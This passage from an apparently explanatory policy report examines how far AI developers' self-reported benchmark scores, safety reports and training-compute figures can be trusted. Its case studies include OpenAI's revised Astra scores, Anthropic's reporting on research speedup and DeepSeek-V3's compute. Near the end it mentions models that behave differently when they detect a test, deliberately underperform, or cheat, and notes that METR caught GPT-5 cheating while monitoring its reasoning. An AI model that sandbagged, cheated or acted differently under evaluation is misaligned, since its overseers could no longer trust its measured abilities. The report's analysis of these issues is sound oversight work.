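The penalties also differ. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, while a lab that exaggerates a benchmark score mostly risks its reputation, unless customers or investors can show that it broke advertising or securities law. But SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, according to the statute's text as archived by AGORA, a database of AI laws. A developer that ran a weak test and honestly believed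 the result may therefore have a defence. This makes the ban least effective at deterring carelessness, and most of the small labs' overclaims look more like carelessness than lies.

A penalty also deters only if someone might discover the misstatement. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's Attorney General.

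Companies in other industries have understated risks despite such laws. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, cites Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These examples have the same weakness as the AI cases, since people remember the companies that were caught. But they show that large, regulated companies with a great deal to lose sometimes mislead the public about safety.

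### How the same faults can hide a danger

Some faults that inflate a marketing score would make a safety report err on the side of caution. If the answers to a biology test leak into a model's training data, the model scores too high and looks more dangerous than it is. A grader that the model can trick has the same effect.

Other test settings can push a score either way. K2 Think got three attempts at each problem while its rivals got one. A developer that wanted a low score on a dangerous task could allow only one attempt and stop the model early, then report the result accurately. Researchers call drawing out a model's best performance elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that on certain tasks elicitation made more difference than switching to another version of the model.

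The UK government's AI Security Institute measured the effects of two of these settings. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. Raising the limit from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added an average of 11.9 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many fields. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, which has very hard mathematics problems. However, the researchers used only 12 of the FrontierMath problems, and the gain varied widely between models. Repeated submissions raised scores on all five main benchmarks, with the largest gain, 17.3 points, on Humanity's Last Exam.

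More tokens made almost no difference to scores on a medical benchmark and a programming benchmark, so a small budget does not always hide ability. But the budget did matter for hacking, one of the abilities SB 53 addresses. McFadyen and colleagues also looked at how ten models performed on 71 hacking exercises with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten were still improving at that limit. A developer that tested with a much lower limit could honestly report a score well below what a patient attacker would achieve. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets, so a test with a fixed limit may understate each generation's ability by more than the last.

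McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer can also make a model look less dangerous by reporting only results obtained with safeguards switched on. If someone later finds a way round the safeguards, those results no longer describe what the model can do. They add that labs have sometimes tuned several versions of a model to a benchmark, or compared a new model with outdated scores for its competitors. They say similar practices might spread to safety testing, but don't claim to have found this happening.

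Even an accidental bug can bias a report, depending on which results the team checks. A team hoping to release a model on schedule has more reason to question an alarming result than a reassuring one. If a broken tool stops the model from completing a hacking task, the low score may go into the report unchecked. According to McCaslin and colleagues, teams often run and review these evaluations under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely.

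### How much should one overclaim change a regulator's mind?

Bayes' rule shows how to weigh an overclaim as evidence. A regulator starts with the odds that a report is materially wrong and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the overclaim if the report is wrong, divided by the probability of seeing it if the report is sound:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

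The figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a given report has a 5 percent chance of being materially wrong, which is odds of 1 to 19, or 0.053. The regulator then learns that a different lab has published an overclaim. To update the odds, the regulator multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that overclaim if this report is wrong divided by its probability if this report is sound. Those probabilities are almost the same, so the ratio should be close to 1, but slightly higher because developers share benchmarks, testing tools and commercial pressures. With a ratio of 1.2, the odds become 0.063 and the chance that the report is materially wrong rises to about 6 percent.

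An overclaim by the company that wrote the report is much stronger evidence, because both documents may rely on the same people, test code and standards of checking. With a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds become 0.21 and the chance rises to about 17 percent.

The starting figure matters as much as the ratio:

| Chance of a material error before the overclaim | After an overclaim by another lab (ratio 1.2) | After an overclaim by the same lab (ratio 4) |
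|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 17.4% |
| 20% | 23.1% | 50% |

On these figures, five overclaims by other labs would raise the 5 percent chance to somewhere between 6 and 12 percent. Multiplying the odds by 1.2 for each overclaim gives nearly 12 percent, but that treats each case as fresh information. Once two labs have published inflated scores because of faulty test code, a third such bug is less surprising and should change the estimate less.

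The ratio of 4 may also be too high for understatements of danger, the errors a regulator cares about most. If a lab's test code inflates its marketing scores, the same code may inflate its scores on dangerous tasks and so overstate the danger. An overclaim is more worrying if the lab picked its best results or never checked them, because those habits can distort a report in either direction.

The estimate matters if it changes what the regulator does. If a check catches every material error, it is worth doing when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm from missing it, exceeds the cost of the check. If that chance is 5 percent, the harm has to be more than 20 times the cost. An overclaim by another lab lowers that figure only to about 17, while an overclaim by the same lab lowers it to just under 6. Where a missed error could contribute to deaths on the scale that SB 53 describes,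 checking would be worthwhile at any of these thresholds, even if no small lab had ever overclaimed.

A lab that has overclaimed may come under the law later, either because it trains a larger model or because the law changes. California's legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that additional legislation may then be needed. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the choices California faces as it implements the law. If coverage widens, the labs' own records will become relevant, and the higher ratio will apply to them.

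An accurate report can still be weak evidence of safety. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains that the value of a clean result depends on how differently the test behaves when the model has the dangerous ability and when it does not. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a test detects the ability 90 percent of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when it is absent. A clean result is then 9.5 times as likely if the ability is absent:

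(1 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.90) = 9.5

If the test detects the ability only 30 percent of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.4. A regulator who began with even odds would be 90 percent confident that the ability was absent after the stronger test and 58 percent confident after the weaker one. Both developers could truthfully report that they had found no dangerous ability.

To learn how often a test detects an ability, a developer has to try the test on a model known to have that ability. The estimate will still be too high if the new model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A regulator who sees only a summary may not know whether the developer ran such a trial.

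### Is public scrutiny enough?

The episodes also support a more optimistic reading, that false claims do not last long and that safety reports would face the same scrutiny if more of them were published. Outsiders exposed most of the errors within days, without a subpoena or government funding, and several labs corrected their figures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar argument about incentives: when companies disclose their safety measures and somebody verifies them, departures from good practice become visible and attract attention.

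Somebody has to be able to verify the claims in a safety report. Outsiders scrutinized the small labs' claims quickly only when they had weights, kernels or full records of test runs, and safety reports usually give them much less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

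When a developer wrongly reports that a model cannot do something, outsiders can refute the claim with a single convincing demonstration, without repeating the whole evaluation. Anyone with access to a commercial model can try. But the public version normally has safeguards, and failing to get past them proves little about what the model can do without them. Someone who succeeds with criminal intent is unlikely to publish the result. And outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally.

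Public scrutiny is therefore a reasonable check on ordinary benchmark scores, but a much weaker one on the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which is often the most important claim in a safety report.

### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have studied the closely related question of when a buyer can believe what a seller chooses to reveal. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the answer with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may be vague but cannot lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the box must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven.

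The same reasoning applies to any group of sellers who all make the same vague statement. Buyers will pay them a price based on the group's average quality, so the best seller gains by making a more precise claim that sets it apart. The next best then has the same reason to do so, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this process unravelling. It can happen without a law that forces sellers to speak, as long as the law stops them lying or anyone can easily check their claims.

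In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom reaches the same result for what he calls a persuasion game, with a regulated firm and its regulator as one example. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a developer with good safety results will publish them in full, and that a regulator should read any vagueness as a sign of bad results. Voluntary reports would then be enough, but California's legislature found that not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient reports, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory.

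Unravelling fails when the reader cannot check a statement. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with a doctor's claim that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world." Good and bad doctors can both say that, so patients learn nothing from it. If good sellers have no other way to prove themselves, buyers treat all sellers as average, and the good ones lose the reward for being better. A statement that a model's catastrophic risk is acceptably low is closer to the doctor's claim than to the number of oranges. If regulators cannot check it, a careful developer struggles to distinguish itself from a careless one.

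Grossman's remedy for such cases is a warranty. A seller who cannot prove that a machine is reliable can promise to pay if it breaks down, and buyers can easily see whether it does. Warranties work less well for catastrophic risk. A reckless developer may never cause a catastrophe, and if it does, the damage may exceed what the company can pay.

Milgrom's result also depends on the buyer being able to detect that the seller has withheld something. He finds that when a buyer can take in only some of the seller's information, the seller reports the most favourable items. Suppose a developer runs ten tests of dangerous abilities, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and reports the three lowest. Those three will average about 18, although the average of all ten is 50. A regulator who knows there were ten tests can work out that the other seven scores were higher, but one who doesn't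 know may take 18 as typical. Milgrom mentions the harder problem of a buyer who cannot verify how much information the seller has, but leaves it unsolved.

Parts of both legal regimes make withholding easier to notice. SB 53's rules on third parties and redactions let a regulator draw conclusions from a missing outside evaluator or a deleted passage, but not from a test the developer never mentioned. The EU code goes further by requiring all relevant results and random samples, so a developer that complies can't choose only the most reassuring examples.

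Silence is also hard to interpret when the developer may not know the answer. In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. A developer that never tested for a dangerous ability has no bad result to hide, and may prefer not to test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that transparency can reveal only the information developers have, and recommends third-party assessments partly for that reason.

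Reporting a risk can also do a company more harm than staying silent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of an expert workshop, warns that people who know about risks may have strong reasons to suppress the information unless the law protects those who disclose it. Participants suggested safe harbours, which shield a company from some liability when it reports a problem. However, a broad shield could also weaken the penalty for causing the problem.

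Mandatory disclosure can stop companies from withholding information when officials can check the facts. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), a paper on how buyers judge AI systems, cites research on food labels. When labelling was voluntary, makers of healthier products tended to disclose and others often did not. Mandatory labels made the bad attributes visible and changed what people bought. But a laboratory can check a food's fat content without the manufacturer's help, whereas an AI developer required to report on an unpublished test can still report it wrongly.

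Finally, the theory assumes that readers are suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in an experiment where one participant had private information and another had to guess it. The informed participants disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many of those guessing did not treat silence as a bad enough sign unless they got repeated feedback. A regulator that never checks reports gets little such feedback, because it seldom learns which reports were wrong.

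## Are the largest developers' own reports more reliable?

The largest developers' reports are mostly more reliable for ordinary benchmark scores. Outsiders who rerun public benchmarks on these companies' models usually get close to the published figures. Outsiders have checked far fewer of the companies' reports on risk, and the results are less reassuring. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but conceded in a private version of the same report that AI might have done so.

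### Reported scores against measured ones

Epoch AI compared published scores with its own measurements on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each of eight developers, it used the best model that it had also tested itself.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Measured score (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
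| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

The standard error indicates how far chance could easily have moved the measured score. Epoch AI divided each gap by it:

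z = (reported score − measured score) / standard error

For Llama 4 Maverick, z is (69.8 − 67.0) / 2.8 = 1. A gap is statistically significant if z is above about 1.96 or below about −1.96, and all eight z values were between −1 and 1. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

Mistral published no GPQA score for its model, so that row uses a third party's result that the company endorsed. Of the seven scores that companies reported themselves, six were higher than the measured score, and the average gap was 1.1 points. If errors were equally likely in both directions, at least six of seven would be too high about 6 percent of the time. The companies may therefore tend to report scores that are slightly too high, but this could also be chance.

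The comparison would miss modest inflation. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a gap must be roughly 4 to 6 points to be significant. The comparison would therefore catch an error as large as the nine-point one in Reflection 70B's MATH score, but not a two-point gain from reporting the best of several runs. A rerun also can't reveal leaked answers, because a model that has memorised the questions will score just as well for an outside tester.

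GPQA scores are also among the easiest self-reports to check. The developers knew that others could repeat the test on the same models, which gave them a good reason to be accurate. They have less reason to expect others to repeat an unpublished test of weapons knowledge.

### The changing figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra in a blog post shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September 2026, withdrew the post, and put it back later that afternoon with different figures. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies for Fortune in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* and found that some figures had changed back by the following evening.

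| Test | Model | First version (%) | Republished version (%) | Next evening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, internal test (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Hallucination rate, internal test (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 78 | 83 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 | 80.5 | 83 |
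| ExploitBench, internal version (hacking) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5 | 11.5 | 11.5, under review |

Several of the changes made Astra look better, at least briefly, but others did not. Two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a medical benchmark, and Sol's higher hacking score narrowed Astra's lead.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the software around it and the run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate. Such variation could account for most of the changes, but not easily for Fable 5.1's fall of nearly ten points. Companies usually take rivals' scores from published leaderboards, and if OpenAI did so here, variation between its own test runs would not explain the drop.

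Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score. They told Forlini that a company can do this very quickly and that it helps with marketing. They also criticised Astra's system card for giving few details of the hallucination test and omitting even the number of questions.

To judge OpenAI's explanation, readers need to know the number of questions in the test. If the test had 100 questions, a rate of 4.2 percent would have a standard error of about 2 points, and a fall to 2 percent could easily be chance. With 5,000 questions, the standard error would be about 0.3 points, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the same fall.

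Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the late changes. He said the model version, settings, harness and grading are typically all still changing in the last days before a launch. He wants companies that revise a score to state what they changed about the test. His account is compatible with the Stanford researchers' suspicion, since a company with several defensible settings can choose the one that gives the best result. OpenAI discloses one such choice in a note on the post, where it explains that each score is the highest at any level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model works on a problem before answering.

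The ExploitBench revision shows how a figure can suit one reader and mislead another. OpenAI considered going back to 5.5 percent because Sol had scored 11.5 percent at a reasoning level that customers could not buy. The lower figure is fairer for customers, but a regulator needs the higher one to assess how dangerous the model would be inside the company or if its weights were stolen.

No outsider has shown that OpenAI's final scores for Astra are false, but other tests gave less favorable results. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as its predecessor and five points behind Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis also measured a hallucination rate of 51 percent on its own knowledge benchmark, compared with 4.2 percent on OpenAI's internal test. Both figures may be correct because the tests are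 different, but OpenAI chose which one to advertise.

### How one model scored both 62.7 and 99.9 percent

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores with two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
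|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

With the standard harness, the model writes its own notes and carries them through the game. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its models to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations, so Astra can build on earlier work instead of reconstructing it from notes. The best run with the adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

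Neither number is false, because they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models under identical conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with its own provider's tools. It now publishes both scores. Any developer can use the same features through OpenAI's API, as TNW points out, so the higher score doesn't depend on anything secret.

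Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading, though. Many news reports, including TNW's, set Astra's 99.9 percent beside 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. OpenAI already knew how much such differences mattered. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's launch, reported that retaining Sol's reasoning and compressing its conversations had tripled the model's score.

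The table also helps explain one of the revisions. Forlini found that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra 98.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, while the live post gave 99.99. ARC Prize lists 98.6 at maximum effort and 99.9 at high effort. OpenAI probably replaced one real result with a slightly better one, in line with its policy of reporting the highest score.

If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous ability, the choice of settings could lower the score in a safety report from 99.9 to 17.5 percent. Even a careful developer may not find the best settings. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 but cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

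### Llama 4 and the version on the leaderboard

Meta faced a more serious accusation in April 2025. It had submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, to LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta released a different version to the public. The company denied artificially boosting its scores, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that it had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini.

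Reflection 70B's developers had also published scores that outsiders could not reproduce with the files they downloaded. Meta caused the same confusion, even though it is a large company with an established research department. But the GPQA score it reported for Llama 4 Maverick was within one standard error of Epoch AI's measurement, so one reliable score does not guarantee that the others are reliable, even for the same model.

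### What Anthropic wrote about the speed of its research

Evidence that a developer has understated a risk is scarce, because someone outside the company has to see both its report and the data behind it. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which has let METR review its risk reports since 2025. In the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read Anthropic's report with and without its redactions and agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low.

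METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model it had made, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Claude was by then too good for most tests of autonomous work, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

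METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of information that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic's report therefore did not give readers good grounds for believing the conclusion, even though METR came to share it.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into its products, and that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

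*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

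The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

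In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was below two, so the public wording was not plainly false. But it understated the speedup, because readers could not tell how close the estimate was to two or that Anthropic thought the true figure might be higher.

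METR published a second, larger study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that, on tasks with clear specifications, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. This finding is about October, so it can't by itself prove that the August report was wrong. It is also very uncertain. Brinsa reports that the team would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 times or three times the old one. METR's main analysis used an index that combines many benchmarks, and its estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks. A relatively slow period before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger.

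Outsiders would have struggled to make even this rough estimate from public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic put the speedup at about 1.7 in an earlier system card, and that the estimate rose to 1.9 when METR added recent unreleased models.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. A committee of Britain's House of Commons asked the company why. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White added that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Anthropic declined to give the committee the full report, but accepted that this makes METR's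 work hard to verify.

Anthropic has since changed its position, saying in an amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

None of this shows that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with revealing much alarming information in August that it did not have to disclose. METR could spot the discrepancy only because Anthropic showed it the private text, on terms that let the company redact METR's findings. Other developers may have understated more without anyone outside noticing. A California official who receives only a summary of the risks from internal use could not make the comparison METR made.

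### What system cards leave out

A report can also understate a risk by omitting the tests that would reveal it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, which are much like system cards. It found that more than 90 percent covered the technical categories, but often fewer than half covered the safety-critical ones. These rates measure only whether a subject appears, so we can learn little from them about the quality of the tests.

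The study also compared recent documents from five leading developers. OpenAI's GPT-5 document covered safety evaluation most extensively, including test attacks on the model by several outside organisations. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 document described the system as a whole in the most detail, and xAI's Grok 4.1 document concentrated on how the model refuses requests and resists manipulation.

An earlier review, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), looked at whether companies tested their models both before and after adding safeguards. Suppose a model with safeguards answers 10 percent of a set of weapons questions correctly. Without them it might score 15 percent, which would mean the model contains little knowledge of weapons, or 80 percent, which would mean the public depends almost entirely on the safeguards. A reader who sees only the 10 percent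 figure can't tell which is the case.

When Google reported on Gemini 1.5's dangerous capabilities, it published only the results with safeguards in place. It said the model refused requests more often than its predecessors but did not give the refusal rates. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model was more complete, and the review called it a valuable precedent. DeepSeek and Alibaba reported no safety evaluations of either kind for the models in the review. These models all date from 2024, before SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied, so companies may report more now.

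DeepSeek and Alibaba also had the two smallest gaps in Epoch AI's comparison, at 0.2 and 0.4 points. The comparison covered later models, but it suggests that a company can report its benchmark scores accurately and still publish little or nothing about safety. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat a record of accurate scores as evidence about a company's safety reporting.

Some omissions may result from a lack of agreed rules. McCaslin and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals for reporting standards and found that none covered the whole evaluation process in a form that developers could easily apply to model cards.

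### Honest reports that are wrong

A developer can publish everything it knows and still misjudge its model's abilities if its tests are too easy. Once a model gets almost every task right, the test no longer shows how much more the model could do. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had reached this point, and that the company was less sure of its "low" risk rating as a result. METR has the same difficulty with public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

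Without a good test, companies fall back on their staff's opinions, which can be far from the figure that matters. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, according to Brinsa. METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both estimates could be right, because a researcher who writes code much faster still has to wait for computing power to run experiments.

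Faults in a benchmark can also make a capable model look weak. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes a method that picks out questions that unusually many models get wrong, then uses a language model to help decide which ones people should review. Across nine popular benchmarks, 84 percent of the questions it flagged had demonstrable flaws. One benchmark accepted "$5" as the correct answer but marked "5 dollars" wrong. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place in one ranking after the researchers corrected the test. If a similar fault affected a test of dangerous abilities, even an honest developer would understate the danger.

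Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed that a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed it. Anthropic then retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It had set the earlier rating without knowing about the gap.

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. It might follow rules more closely than it would in ordinary use, or perform below its real ability. A developer that accurately reports such results will unintentionally mislead readers, and repeating the same test may only reproduce the error.

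Outside evaluators also have to check whether a model is deliberately underperforming, and they may need the developer's help. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, it had another AI system review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that such underperformance was unlikely, although the review caught many cases of cheating. METR also relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist for its confidence that its measurements were not misleading.

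## Can outsiders check the computing power a developer reports?

Outsiders can often tell whether a developer's figure for training compute is plausible, but they can rarely prove it is true. This figure matters more than most self-reports because it decides which companies the laws cover. Developers calculate their own totals, and a developer whose total is below the threshold avoids the strictest duties, including showing officials its safety tests.

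### Two methods of counting

The European Commission lets developers estimate training compute either with the formula 6ND or from the number of chips, their hours of use and their speed. The hardware estimate depends heavily on utilisation, the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. Utilisation never reaches 100 percent, because chips spend some of the time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts typical utilisation for language models at 20 to 60 percent. If an official knew only the number of chips and the hours, the highest plausible estimate would therefore be three times the lowest.

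The hardware method counts everything the chips did, whatever the training technique, while the formula covers only the main training run. But the hardware method can't separate one activity from another.

The Commission allows the same 30 percent margin of error whichever method the developer chooses. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both methods so that officials can compare the results.

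### Checking DeepSeek-V3

Few developers publish enough information for outsiders to try both methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so for DeepSeek-V3, a language model it released in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any given token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active parameters in such a model, which gives:

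C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is a third of the EU threshold and about 3 percent of California's. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, six times the EU threshold, so whether the model appears to fall under the strictest rules depends only on the choice of N.

The hardware figures help settle that choice. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic. At the 989 trillion operations a second that the Commission uses for the H100, the chips could have performed at most:

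(2.788 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) = 9.9 × 10^24 operations

The 3.3 × 10^24 operations from the formula are 33 percent of this maximum, well within the usual range. To reach the larger count of 6.0 × 10^25 in these hours, the chips would have had to run at about six times their peak speed, which is impossible.

The 989 trillion figure, however, is for 16-bit numbers, and DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process about twice as fast. Measured against the 8-bit peak, utilisation falls to 17 percent, slightly below the usual range. DeepSeek mixed the two formats, so the appropriate figure is between the 8-bit and 16-bit results.

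An official with only the chip-hours could reach very different totals:

| Assumed utilisation | Total at the 16-bit peak | Total at the 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| 50% (the value in the Commission's examples) | 5.0 × 10^24 | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| 60% | 6.0 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

The last of these is above the EU threshold. To narrow the range, the official would have to ask the developer about utilisation and number format, and so would again depend on a self-report.

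DeepSeek's other figures also agree with one another. The company reported 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to 2.664 million hours for the main training run. That would take 54 days on its cluster of 2,048 chips, and DeepSeek said the run took less than two months. Of the remaining hours, 119,000 went to teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 to later training.

But all these numbers come from DeepSeek. It would have crossed the EU threshold if it had trained the model on about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it reported. Nothing suggests that it did, but if it had and then reported only a third of both the tokens and the hours, the two estimates would match just as well.

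### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek calculated a training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying its chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Its technical report states that this excludes earlier research and trial experiments, but other authors often left that out. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, gives the cost as about $5.5 million without mentioning the exclusions. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) also omits them when it compares $5–6 million with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it applies DeepSeek's figure to an updated version of DeepSeek-V3 from March 2025.

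The exclusion makes DeepSeek's figure a poor guide to the cost of developing such a model, which is what readers used it for. It hardly affects the EU's legal calculation, which also leaves out such research, so the figure was suitable for that purpose.

The low cost also led to a dispute about how many chips DeepSeek had. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which US export rules barred from sale to China. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also estimated about 50,000 chips, but it said they were a mix of types from the same generation, some of which were legal to export to China at the time.

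Even if these estimates are right, they don't contradict the reported training run, because a company can own many chips and use 2,048 of them for one model. A fleet of 50,000 chips could supply the 2.788 million chip-hours in 56 hours, which would leave the company room for other training runs that it had not reported.

### What the arithmetic cannot catch

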